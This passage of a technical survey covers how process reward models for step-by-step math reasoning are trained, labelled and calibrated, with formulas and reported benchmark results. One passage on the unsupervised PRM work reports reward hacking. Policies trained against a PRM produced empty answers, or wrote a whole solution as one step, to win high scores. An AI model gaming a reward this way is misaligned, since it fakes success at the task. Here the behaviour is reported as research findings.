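The first three steps of the pencil solution have predicted validities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The probability of a first error is 0.1 at step 1, 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 at step 2, and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 at step 3. The remaining 0.216 is the probability that all three steps are valid.

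Training maximises the logarithm of $P(j)$ at the true position. For an error at step 3, this is $\log 0.9 + \log 0.8 + \log 0.7$, which is the negative of the cross-entropy for the labels 1, 1, 0. So the two methods are the same for a dataset whose labels stop at the first error, like PRM800K. They differ if the dataset also marks every later step as 0, as Math-Shepherd's does. Cross-entropy then has extra terms for the later steps, and each score estimates the probability that the whole prefix is free of errors.

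The distribution offers another way to read the scores. Suppose a PRM gives each of four steps a validity of 0.6. Under the usual rule, the first error is the first step that scores below 0.5, so this solution has none. But the probability that all four steps are valid is only 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, and the most likely position of the first error is step 1, with probability 0.4.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) add the outcome to this loss in *Linking Process to Outcome*. For a solution with a correct answer, they maximise the product of all the validities. For a failed solution, they maximise both $P(j)$ and the probability of at least one error, which is 1 − 0.216 = 0.784 in the example. They criticise ordinary PRMs for judging each step in isolation. The ordinary PRM loss does have a separate term for each step, but the network computes every score from the whole prefix.

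Their method also assumes that an answer is correct exactly when the solution contains no error, an assumption that often fails on hard problems. It still did slightly better than plain cross-entropy in most best-of-N tests. With 128 candidates, it scored 56.6% against 54.6% on MATH problems for one policy and 50.6% against 47.6% for another. Without the error positions, accuracy for the first policy was 38.2%, and with positions for only a tenth of the data it was 47.6%.

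### Training without labels

The first-error distribution is also the basis of the label-free method of Gadetsky and colleagues, which relies on an ordinary language model's probabilities for a plus or a minus sign after each step. With $p_k^+$ and $p_k^-$ for these probabilities, the score of position $j$ has the same form as $\log P(j)$:

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{k<j} \log p_k^+$$

The PRM's own distribution $p$ over positions should then put its weight on high-scoring positions without becoming overconfident. The training maximises

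$$\mathbb{E}_{j \sim p}[S(j)] + \gamma H(p)$$

where the entropy $H(p)$ measures how spread out the distribution is and $\gamma$ sets its importance. For a single solution the maximum is at $p(j) \propto e^{S(j)/\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 1$ the PRM would therefore just copy the language model's own judgement, and there would be little point in training it.

The improvement must come from scoring solutions jointly, about 13 at a time. In this setting, the distribution collapsed onto single positions by the 400th update with $\gamma = 1$ and stayed nearly uniform with $\gamma = 9$, so the researchers chose 3. For a single solution, $\gamma = 3$ amounts to taking the cube root of each probability and rescaling, which would turn the 0.504 above into 0.33. Because the spread of the scores depends partly on $\gamma$, one shouldn't expect them to be calibrated, that is, to match observed frequencies.

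The trained PRM had an average $F_1$ score of about 48 on ProcessBench, up from about 37 for the language model judging solutions one at a time. It located 34% of the errors in flawed Omni-MATH solutions, up from 19%. These are large gains, but the PRM trained on human labels in the earlier comparison reached an average $F_1$ of 56.5 with half as many parameters.

In best-of-8 selection, the unsupervised PRM averaged 60.1% over three benchmarks, while nine other PRMs, including a supervised counterpart trained on PRM800K's labels, scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. A perfect selector would have reached 69.1%. The unsupervised PRM is competitive, but this test barely separates good PRMs from bad ones. The unsupervised PRM helped small models most. A 1-billion-parameter model using 256 candidates and PRM-guided tree search scored 6.9 points higher than with majority voting, but majority voting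 was hard to beat for larger models.

The PRM also served as the only reward in reinforcement learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model trained this way averaged 47.3% on the three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when the reward came from checking final answers. The supervised twin was much more prone to reward hacking, where the policy raises the reward without doing the task better. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the twin as its reward collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations, producing empty or nearly empty answers that the twin scored highly.

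To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues used ordinary supervised learning to train another PRM on labels produced by the unsupervised one. The policy stopped giving empty answers but learned to exploit the PRM in a different way, by writing the entire solution as a single step. The pattern of labels therefore seems to matter more for this failure than the training method does.

### Losses that only rank

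Search and reinforcement learning both depend on which steps score higher than others, so some researchers train PRMs on comparisons. Li and Li's process Q-value model (PQM) is based on a theorem about success probability under an ideal policy. If such a policy usually follows a correct prefix with a correct step, and succeeds more often from correct prefixes than from flawed ones, then success probability rises with each correct step and falls with each wrong one, and is much higher after correct steps than after wrong ones.

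The theorem treats all correct steps alike, so it doesn't account for correct steps that make no progress toward the answer. The pattern still held on average when Li and Li ran 32 rollouts from each step of 256 solutions. Estimated success was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones.

PQM's loss turns the expected order into a series of contests. Let $Q_k$ be the raw score of step $k$, and $C$ and $W$ the correct and wrong steps. The prompt counts as correct step 0, with a fixed score of 0:

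$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PQM}} = -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{t \in C} \log \frac{e^{Q_t}}{\sum_{q \in C,\, q \le t} e^{Q_q} + \sum_{w \in W} e^{Q_w + \zeta}}$$

The loss trains the model to score each correct step above the earlier correct steps and above all the wrong steps, whose scores are first raised by a margin $\zeta$. In the pencil solution, step 2 is compared with the prompt, step 1, step 3 and step 4. The loss ignores the order among the wrong steps. Including that order made the results worse, probably because every step after the first error in Math-Shepherd's data is marked wrong without being checked.

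Li and Li report that PQM's largest gain over cross-entropy was from 39.8% to 51.4%, when choosing among 128 solutions that Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote for competition problems. For the other two policies the gain was about two points at best, and with a different $\zeta$ PQM did slightly worse than cross-entropy. Zhang, Shan and colleagues retrained both models on the same data, and with 128 candidates PQM was ahead by about one point in three of four settings and behind by 1.7 in the fourth. Ranking seems to help selection a little, but not reliably.

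A ranking loses the absolute level of the score. PQM gives every prompt a score of 0, or 0.5 after the logistic function, whether the policy solves the problem 98% of the time or 2%. Li and Li's own example shows the effect within one solution. The model solves an equation and makes a sign error in step 4:

| Loss | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 (error) | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
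| Cross-entropy | 0.916 | 0.882 | 0.848 | 0.628 | 0.584 | 0.489 | 0.399 |
| PQM | 0.424 | 0.487 | 0.482 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

PQM's scores drop sharply at the error, while cross-entropy's fall gradually. But with a threshold of 0.5, PQM would reject the correct first step, and cross-entropy would place the error two steps late. A lower threshold corrects PQM's mistake here, but choosing it requires labelled examples.

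Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, compare only steps that follow the same prefix. Their method, PRISM, takes a good next step $z^+$ and a bad one $z^-$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SC}} = -\log \sigma\big( r(s, z^+) - r(s, z^-) \big)$$

Adding the same amount to both scores leaves this loss unchanged. A PRM can learn from it which of two continuations is better, but not whether either is good or how a step compares with one that follows a different prefix. That is enough for choosing the next step, but not for choosing between complete solutions, setting a threshold or computing an advantage. PRISM avoids part of the problem by starting from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose scores already have a meaningful scale from cross-entropy training.

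The aim is to reduce false positives. On PRMBench, a benchmark of individual steps, the original PRM approved 69.3% of the wrong steps. Agrawal and colleagues argue that false positives limit best-of-N while false negatives only slow it down. Suppose a scorer either approves or rejects each solution, a share $p$ of the candidates is right, $\alpha$ is the false positive rate and $\beta$ the false negative rate. With many candidates, the chance of choosing a right one approaches

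$$\frac{p(1 - \beta)}{p(1 - \beta) + (1 - p)\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0, the limit is 1 for any $\beta$ below 1, which is the case they have in mind. Any real scorer has a positive $\alpha$, so false negatives lower the limit too.

PRISM cut the false positive rate to 47.1% and raised the false negative rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. If half the candidates were right and these rates applied to whole solutions, the limit would rise from 58% to 65%, so the trade is worth making. A stricter threshold also reduces false positives and adds false negatives, but Agrawal and colleagues found that PRISM had a better trade-off across thresholds.

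The pairwise loss accounts for only part of this improvement. On identical data, the false positive rate was 67.3% after further training with cross-entropy and 61.8% with the pairwise loss. The rest of the improvement came with additional training pairs, which use a later step of the same solution as the bad continuation. Such a step may be true but premature, so the PRM also learns to reject steps that contain no error. After the last reported training round, it located 58.5% of the errors in OlympiadBench solutions, up from 54.6%, but accepted only 72.6% of the correct solutions, down from 85.5%, and its $F_1$ score fell from 66.7 to 64.8. When a small policy was trained with GRPO, using PRISM as the reward instead of the original PRM raised accuracy on GSM8K from 31.2% to 42.5% but lowered it slightly on two of the harder benchmarks.

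### Writing out a check first

These PRMs all score a step in one pass, without writing out any reasoning. A generative PRM writes a check of the step and then answers "Yes" or "No", and its score is the probability of "Yes". Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) developed this method for complete solutions in *Generative Verifiers*. In one of their examples, two streaming services cost $10 each, but the solution counts only $10 for the two together. A classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier found the mistake and scored the solution 0.0015, averaged over 32 written checks. Using this verifier to choose among solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%.

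The averaging has a justification in the loss. Training a model to predict the next token is also cross-entropy training, so the ideal model reproduces the joint distribution of checks and verdicts. With $c$ for a written check,

$$P(\text{Yes} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[ P(\text{Yes} \mid s, c) \big]$$

and an average over sampled checks estimates the same conditional probability that a classifier outputs directly. A single check is a noisy estimate, because by the time the model has written "this step is wrong" the verdict is more or less settled.

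Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, apply the method to single steps. Their model writes an analysis and a short Python program, runs the program, and gives its verdict after reading the output. They trained it on 23,000 examples whose checks came from a larger model, QwQ-32B. These are the average $F_1$ scores on ProcessBench for versions with 7 billion parameters:

| Version | $F_1$ |
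|---|---|
| Yes or no without a check | 60.0 |
| One written check | 75.2 |
| Eight checks, averaged | 80.5 |
| Eight checks, trained on text analysis only | 78.8 |
| Eight checks, trained on programs only | 69.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the written analysis. Some probably comes from QwQ-32B, which scores 83.7 itself, because its checks contain much more information than the yes/no labels the first version learned from. Still, a 7-billion-parameter model with eight checks beat the 78.3 scored by the 72-billion-parameter classifier trained on filtered labels.

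GenPRM needs more computation than a classifier, which scores every step of a solution in one pass. GenPRM writes paragraphs of text for each step, and each check depends on the earlier ones. On a set of competition problems, Zhao and colleagues found that sampling more solutions and taking the most common answer worked better than written checks unless the token budget was large. The extra computation matters more in reinforcement learning, because the PRM has to score every output the policy produces during training.

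## Assumptions about how prefix labels are distributed

Cross-entropy training moves a PRM's score towards the average label for a prefix, but most datasets contain only one label for each prefix. The way labels are produced determines how far that label lies from the average and whether the average is what the developer wants to know.

### Rollouts as binomial draws

Suppose that every rollout from a prefix succeeds with the same probability $q$ and that the rollouts don't influence each other. The number of successes $K$ among $N$ rollouts then follows a binomial distribution:

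$$P(K = k) = \binom{N}{k} q^k (1 - q)^{N-k}$$

From this one can work out how noisy the labels are. A single rollout is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is $q$ and its variance $q(1-q)$. The variances of $N$ independent rollouts add up to $Nq(1-q)$, and dividing the count by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$. The soft label $K/N$ therefore has mean $q$ and standard error

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}}$$

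Rollouts from the false division in the pencil solution succeed with probability 0.15. With eight rollouts, the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 8), or about 0.13, which is nearly as large as the success probability. The hard label is wrong with probability 1 − 0.85⁸, the 73% found earlier. With 16 rollouts, the standard error falls to 0.09, but the hard label is wrong 93% of the time.

The noise is worse for advantages, because an advantage is the difference between two success probabilities and the variances of the two estimates add. A few rollouts per prefix can therefore reveal a large mistake but not a small contribution. Step 1 of the pencil solution raises the success probability from 0.50 to 0.60. With eight rollouts at each prefix, the estimate of this gain has a standard error of 0.25, and reducing that to 0.05 would take about 200 rollouts per prefix. The drop of 0.60 at the false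 division is three times its standard error of 0.20.

The binomial model also justifies the usual loss. If the PRM predicts $r$, the log-likelihood of the observed count is

$$\log P(K) = \log \binom{N}{K} + K \log r + (N - K) \log (1 - r)$$

The first term does not depend on $r$, and the rest is $-N$ times the cross-entropy with the soft label $K/N$. So when all prefixes have the same number of rollouts, training on soft labels is the same as fitting the binomial model.

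Independence is easy to guarantee for mathematics problems, where a program draws each rollout separately from the same text, but it can fail for agents. If a developer restarts an agent eight times from one saved state of a computer, all eight rollouts share whatever the log omits, such as the contents of an unopened file. Suppose the agent always succeeds with half of the possible file contents and always fails with the other half. The success probability given the log is 0.5, but every soft label is 0 or 1, and eight rollouts provide no more information about that probability than one. A faulty answer checker makes $K$ count accepted answers instead of correct ones, which introduces a bias that more rollouts cannot remove.

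### A belief about the success probability

A score of 0.5 can mean that a prefix leads to success half of the time, or that the PRM can't tell. BetaPRM, the method introduced in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, separates these cases by predicting a distribution over the success probability. It uses the Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A more readable pair is the mean $\mu$ and the concentration $\kappa$:

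$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}, \qquad \kappa = \alpha + \beta, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa + 1}}$$

The mean $\mu$ is the usual score. The concentration $\kappa$ determines how tightly the belief, which has standard deviation $\sigma$, clusters around the mean. BetaPRM computes $\mu$ from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the step marker and $\kappa$ from an extra linear layer.

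Averaging the binomial distribution over all values of $q$, weighted by this belief, gives the Beta-Binomial distribution. With $B$ for the Beta function,

$$P(K \mid N, \alpha, \beta) = \binom{N}{K} \frac{B(K + \alpha,\; N - K + \beta)}{B(\alpha, \beta)}$$

and training maximises the logarithm of this probability. For eight rollouts and a mean of 0.15, one can compare a fixed success probability with a belief of concentration 4, the value at which BetaPRM starts its training:

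| Successes in 8 rollouts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability exactly 0.15 | 27% | 38% | 24% | 8% | 2% |
| Belief with mean 0.15 and concentration 4 | 47% | 22% | 13% | 8% | 10% |

A low concentration $\kappa$ gives more probability to extreme counts, so the loss is smaller when the mean $\mu$ is far off, while a high concentration gives a smaller loss when the counts are close to the mean. With only one rollout per prefix, the formula reduces to $\mu$ for a success, whatever $\kappa$ is, so the PRM can learn a concentration only from counts of two or more rollouts.

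Cross-entropy on the ratio is already the binomial likelihood and has the right minimum, so *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* goes too far in criticising ordinary training for treating a noisy ratio as an exact target. Any gain must come from the added concentration parameter, which can capture how much the success probability varies among prefixes that the network treats as similar.

BetaPRM's loss contains another term, proportional to $|\mu - K/N|\,\kappa$, which lowers the concentration $\kappa$ where the mean $\mu$ differs from the observed ratio $K/N$. But sampling noise makes the two differ even when the mean is exactly right, most of all for prefixes that succeed about half the time. The term improved selection by 1.02 points on average, though it also makes $\kappa$ harder to interpret as a statistical quantity.

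The tests used problems with images. The training set, VisualPRM400K-v1.1, has about 565,000 solutions with 3.2 million steps. For each step, it records the number of successes in 16 rollouts. The researchers trained four base models and had each resulting PRM choose one of 16 solutions to each problem in four benchmarks. BetaPRM ranked solutions by their average $\mu$, minus a penalty for the share of steps with $\sigma$ above a cutoff. It beat a standard PRM by 1.29 to 3.37 points on average, depending on the base model. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because BetaPRM's penalty and cutoff were chosen from a grid of 15 settings, while the standard PRM used a plain average with nothing to tune.

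The second test used the concentration to save computation. The procedure starts with four solutions and stops if the pessimistic score of the best one exceeds the optimistic score of every other. Otherwise it takes the closest rival, cuts it off before a weak or uncertain step, and samples four new continuations from there, up to 16 solutions in total. This used 16.76% to 33.57% fewer tokens than always sampling 16 and was slightly more accurate on all four benchmarks. With a standard PRM and $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ as a stand-in for $\sigma$, accuracy was 0.7 to 3.6 points lower. The stand-in treats all scores of 0.5 as equally uncertain, so the learned concentration probably contains additional information.

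The BetaPRM experiments did not include text-only problems or reinforcement learning, and they did not measure whether the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. They compared BetaPRM only with a PRM trained on soft labels. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, trained on the same data with hard labels and detected errors better on VisualProcessBench, a collection of steps marked by humans. With the base model InternVL2.5-8B, hard labels scored 65.1, soft labels 61.5 and BetaPRM 61.0.

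An independent test has since filled one of these gaps by measuring expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of calibration. ECE sorts the scores into bins, takes the gap between the average score and the observed success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of scores in it. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, found an average ECE of 0.286 for BetaPRM and 0.257 for a standard PRM. BetaPRM was still slightly better at choosing among 16 solutions, with 55.7% accuracy against 55.0%, but that difference is no larger than the typical variation between training runs on a single benchmark. Modelling reliability may help with selection, but it did not make the mean itself more accurate.

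### Errors that favour one label

As estimates of success probability, rollout labels are noisy but unbiased. If the developer wants to know whether a prefix is correct, the errors have a direction. Let $a$ be the chance that a flawed prefix gets the label 1, and $b$ the chance that a sound prefix gets the label 0. For a prefix that is sound with probability $p$, the ideal score is then

$$P(y = 1) = a + (1 - a - b)\,p$$

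If both error rates equal $\eta$, with $\eta$ below one half, the noise moves scores towards 0.5 but preserves their ranking, and the score still exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p$ does. With unequal rates of $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.1$, the score crosses 0.5 at $p = 0.2$, so a PRM with a threshold of 0.5 accepts prefixes that have up to an 80% chance of being flawed. With $a = 0.73$, as for the false division, the same threshold would usually accept every prefix.

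The two rates also vary from problem to problem. A strong continuation policy repairs mistakes in easy problems, which raises $a$, and a weak one fails to finish sound prefixes of hard problems, which raises $b$. The ranking of prefixes from different problems then becomes unreliable too.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured this pattern on ProcessBench. Four small open models each ran eight rollouts per step, and the researchers compared the first step with no successful rollouts to the first error marked by human experts. They also measured each model's "self-confidence" on a problem, which is the share of 16 full attempts it got right. Labels that placed the error too early came mostly from problems with low self-confidence. Labels that placed it too late came mostly from problems with high self-confidence for the Qwen models, but were spread more evenly for the Llama models.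 When self-confidence was high, late labels were usually only slightly late.

SCAN uses these patterns to clean the labels without a second judge. It accepts solutions with correct answers as positive examples if the policy usually solves the problem, and it spends rollouts only on failed solutions. Steps well before the first step without a success get the label 1. For the last two steps before it, SCAN divides the soft label by the self-confidence and caps the result at 1:

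$$\hat{y}_k = \min\left(\frac{K_k / N}{\text{self-confidence}},\; 1\right)$$

The policy solves the pencil problem in half of its attempts, so its self-confidence is 0.50. With enough rollouts to measure the success probabilities exactly, the labels would be:

| Label | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Hard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SCAN | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
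| Correctness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing a prefix's success rate by that of the bare prompt assumes that the policy's weakness lowers every prefix's success probability by the same factor. For a harmless first step in an olympiad problem, both rates might be 0.02, so the division would correctly give the step a label of 1. But a flawed step would also get a label of 1 if the policy discarded the step and started over, since the flawed prefix would then succeed as often as the bare prompt. SCAN avoids many such cases by leaving out problems that the policy seldom solves, so the PRM learns less about hard problems.

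Trained on 101,000 examples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the PRM reached an average $F_1$ of 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as the 56.5 from human labels. Adding data from two other models raised it to 59.1. Ding and colleagues estimate that their method needs 6% as much inference compute as ordinary rollout labelling. Their headline improvement, from 19.9 to 59.1, overstates the effect of removing label noise, because 19.9 is the score of an untrained model prompted to judge solutions. A fairer baseline is 28.9, the score of the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's uncorrected labels.

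Another approach looks for self-correction in the rollouts. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu et al., 2026) uses a language model to check whether each successful rollout explicitly revises the step being labeled. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. In the pencil example, the 15 successful continuations out of 100 all repair the division, so a model that caught every repair would lower the label of step 3 from 0.15 to 0. The method misses rollouts that use the right number without mentioning the error, and it doesn't raise the labels of sound steps from which the policy can't reach the correct answer.

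To fix labels that are still wrong after a first correction, Xie and colleagues train a PRM, use it to score its own training data, and replace a label with the PRM's score wherever the two differ by more than a threshold. They repeat this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They reason that most labels are right after the first correction, so a large difference suggests a wrong label. Their own check of label quality gives this only modest support. For the policy they used to build the training set, the corrected labels agreed with about 69% of the human marks on steps from PRM800K, up from about 67%. If the labels are wrong in a consistent way, the PRM will learn the error and its scores will match the wrong labels, leaving them uncorrected.

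The procedure still improved the PRM a great deal. These are results for a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on 128,000 solutions, with the best-of-8 column showing average accuracy over four benchmarks:

| Training labels | Average $F_1$ on ProcessBench | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rollout labels | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| After removing self-corrected successes | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| After three rounds of relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9 |

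Taking the most common of the eight answers gave 75.8, so the cleaned labels mainly stopped the PRM from making answer selection worse. In one example, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on uncorrected labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final version gave it 35.8. Xie and colleagues did not test the PRM in reinforcement learning.

Both methods produce PRMs that find more errors than PRMs trained on raw rollout labels, but these PRMs still reject many correct solutions to hard problems. On correct solutions to Omni-MATH problems, the best SCAN model accepts 53.1% and Xie and colleagues' final PRM accepts 61.9%, compared with 86.3% for the PRM trained on human labels. These rejections are what one would expect if weak continuation policies had marked correct steps as wrong.

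Li and colleagues analyse the same noise in PRMs for problems with images. They ask how likely it is that a prefix with at least one success has a success probability below some threshold $\tau$. If the success probabilities of prefixes follow a Beta distribution with parameters $a_0$ and $b_0$, then after $K$ successes in $N$ rollouts

$$q \mid K \sim \text{Beta}(a_0 + K,\; b_0 + N - K)$$

With $\tau = 0.2$, 16 rollouts and a flat prior ($a_0 = b_0 = 1$), the chance that the success probability is below 0.2 is 88% if one rollout succeeds, 24% if four do and 0.3% if eight do. The hard rule assigns label 1 in all three cases.

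To see what bad labels do to training, Li and colleagues assume that each label flips with probability $\eta$ and calculate the average squared gradient of an ideal PRM. For a step that is correct with probability $p$, this is proportional to $p(1-p)$ with clean labels and to

$$(1 - 4\eta)\,p(1-p) + \eta$$

with noisy ones. For an obviously correct step with $p = 0.99$, a flip rate of 10% raises it from 0.0099 to 0.106, more than tenfold, and nearly all of the increase is noise. This would explain why more data helped little in their experiments. A random quarter of the 565,000 solutions gave a score of 63.4 on VisualProcessBench, and the full set gave 65.1. The formula assumes symmetric flips, though, so it describes how noise slows training but leaves out the bias that one-sided errors cause.

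Their remedy is to select solutions. Let $p_{\text{pos}}$ be the share of a solution's steps with the label 1 and $R$ the average soft label of those steps. The selection score is

$$\big(p_{\text{pos}}(1 - p_{\text{pos}}) + 0.05\big)\, R$$

The score favours solutions that contain both labels and whose positive steps usually lead to success. If the pencil solution has 10, 12, 2 and 0 successes in 16 rollouts, then $p_{\text{pos}}$ is 0.75, $R$ is 0.5, and the score is about 0.12. A solution without any negative step scores at most 0.05. The difference matters because only 7.7% of the solutions in the dataset have both kinds of label. With InternVL2.5-8B, the best tenth of the data by this score gave 65.5, slightly above the full set, while a random tenth gave 62.9. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, matching the full set took a quarter of the data.

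A stricter rule for positive labels lowered scores in Li and colleagues' experiments, as it did in Zhang and colleagues'. Scores fell from 65.1 to 64.3 when Li and colleagues required more than one success in 16, and to 63.0 when they required more than two. If positive labels with few successes were mostly mistakes, the stricter rule should have raised scores. A low count alone can't separate repaired mistakes from sound steps in hard problems.

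### Labels that go stale

Even a perfect estimate of success probability holds only for the policy that wrote the rollouts. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that labelled the data and $\pi_2$ the one whose outputs the PRM now scores. Qiao and colleagues split the error of a score $r$ into two parts:

$$r - V^{\pi_2}(s) = \big(r - V^{\pi_1}(s)\big) + \big(V^{\pi_1}(s) - V^{\pi_2}(s)\big)$$

Better training can shrink the first part. The second part is the difference between the policies, which remains no matter how much data $\pi_1$ labels. In the earlier example of a half-finished proof, this difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

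To observe the two parts separately, Qiao and colleagues trained a PRM on the counts in VisualPRM400K-v1.1. On new problems of a familiar kind, its errors relative to the original rollout counts centred on zero. The errors were much larger on geometry problems that they had left out of training. When a weaker 2-billion-parameter policy finished the prefixes, the PRM's scores were too high on average even for familiar problems, and more so for unfamiliar ones.

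Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, provide the broadest measurements. They compared the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with rollout success rates for six policies on two test sets, MATH500 and the harder AIME24-25, which has competition problems from 2024 and 2025. The "solved" columns give the policy's accuracy with a single attempt:

| Policy | MATH500 solved | ECE on MATH500 | AIME solved | ECE on AIME |
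|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.4% | 0.236 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 2.7% | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 9.3% | 0.401 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 8.9% | 0.355 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 7.8% | 0.476 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 14.1% | 0.508 |

Most of the error is overestimation, and it was worse on harder problems for five of the six policies. Park and colleagues add that it is worse for weaker policies. This is true on MATH500 but not on AIME, where the most accurate policy has the largest error. The two R1 models write long solutions with detours and corrections, probably unlike those in the PRM's training data, so the difference in style may affect the error as much as the difference in ability.

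Some of this gap arises because Qwen2.5-Math-PRM learned from labels filtered to reflect correctness. It should therefore give a high score to a sound prefix that a weak policy can't finish, and that score is misleading only if read as a success probability.

Adaptive sampling depends on exactly that reading. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability $C$ is

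$$n = \frac{\log(1 - C)}{\log(1 - p)}$$

rounded up. For $C = 0.99$ and $p = 0.15$, this is 29 attempts, but a PRM that reports 0.95 would stop after 2. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the original scores led to about one attempt per question out of a possible 64. Llama-3.2-1B then solved 22.8% of MATH500, compared with 47.6% when it always used all 64. Ordinary best-of-N is less sensitive, because raising all scores by the same amount does not change which solution ranks first.

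To correct the scores, Park and colleagues gave the PRM a new output layer and trained it on rollouts from the policy in use, for 500 questions. The layer predicts quantiles, such as a value that the true success probability exceeds nine times out of ten, so that adaptive sampling can use a cautious estimate. With this layer, Llama-3.2-1B solved 46.2% of MATH500 using 64% of the attempts. The ECE on AIME fell below 0.1 for all six policies. However, for a policy that solves 0.4% of the problems, a PRM can achieve this by always predicting a value near zero, and Park and colleagues warn that ECE rewards constant predictions. The method saved little on AIME, where it used 91% to 100% of the attempts.

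*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) refines this correction. Quantiles trained separately can cross, so that the 60% quantile is below the 50% quantile. Its method uses optimal transport, a technique for mapping one distribution onto another, to learn a single increasing function that gives every quantile. For PRMs that already ranked prefixes well, the results were better calibrated than those from Park and colleagues' layer. Both methods require new rollouts from the target policy.

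Qiao and colleagues' own method, BayesianPRM, doesn't require them. It attaches several output layers to one network, gives more weight to those that best explain held-out rollout counts, and then shifts weight towards the lower predictions by multiplying each layer's weight by $e^{-r/\beta}$, where $r$ is that layer's prediction. If two equally weighted layers predict 0.3 and 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the combined score is 0.42 instead of 0.50. This reduced the average ECE from 0.257 to 0.186 and raised best-of-16 accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%. But the shift changes the score only where the layers disagree, and always lowers it. If the new policy is stronger than the one that labelled the data, the old labels are too low and the shift makes the error larger.

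Reinforcement learning can produce this situation because the policy is supposed to improve, and its style changes, while the PRM stays the same. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that these changes may make the PRM's scores miscalibrated or easier to exploit, and recommends tracking the score distribution and independently checking high-scoring examples. Park, Ma, Qiao and their colleagues all measured calibration for fixed policies.

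*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a judge of complete answers during training, over 25,600 samples per run from a small policy as it learned. The judge had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model, and the gap between its reward and the true accuracy stayed flat throughout. These results don't carry over directly to PRMs. The judge only had to handle new kinds of text, because whether a finished answer is correct doesn't depend on which policy wrote it. A PRM also has to handle changing labels, because the success probability of the same prefix changes with every update to the policy.

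## Learning prefix scores from final outcomes alone

Human labellers, judges and rollouts all add work for every step. The labelling method that takes the least work checks only the final answer. The developer samples complete solutions, marks each one right or wrong, and copies that mark to every prefix of the solution. The failed pencil solution then has the labels 0, 0, 0, 0. If the model corrects the division in step 4 and reaches 16, the labels are 1, 1, 1, 1, and the prefix with the false division counts as a success.

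### One outcome as a sample for every prefix

Copied labels are poor marks of correctness, but they are sound estimates of success probability. Whatever follows a prefix in a sampled solution is itself one rollout from that prefix. With $\pi_b$ for the policy that wrote the solution and $o$ for its outcome label,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,o \mid s_k\,] = P(o = 1 \mid s_k) = V^{\pi_b}(s_k)$$

Each copied label is therefore an unbiased estimate of the success probability, based on a single sample. In the pencil example, the labels average 0.60 after step 1 and 0.15 after the false division. Individual labels are very noisy, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.36. But minimizing cross-entropy pushes the PRM's prediction toward the average label, so the PRM can still learn the success probability from enough solutions.

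For the same computation, copying a solution's final outcome to each of its steps gives many more labels than rollouts do. Eight rollouts from each of four steps take 32 completions and give 4 labels, while 32 new four-step solutions give 128. Those 128 labels contain less information than 128 independent labels would, because all four labels on a solution depend on the same outcome, and an error in the last line sets them all to 0.

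The estimate is unbiased only if the developer doesn't select solutions by outcome. Suppose a policy solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and the developer keeps equal numbers of right and wrong solutions by discarding eight of every nine failures. This multiplies the odds of success at every prefix by nine, so a success probability of 0.10 becomes an average label of 0.50, and 0.50 becomes 0.90. The order of the prefixes within the problem doesn't change, but the labels no longer show that the problem is hard.

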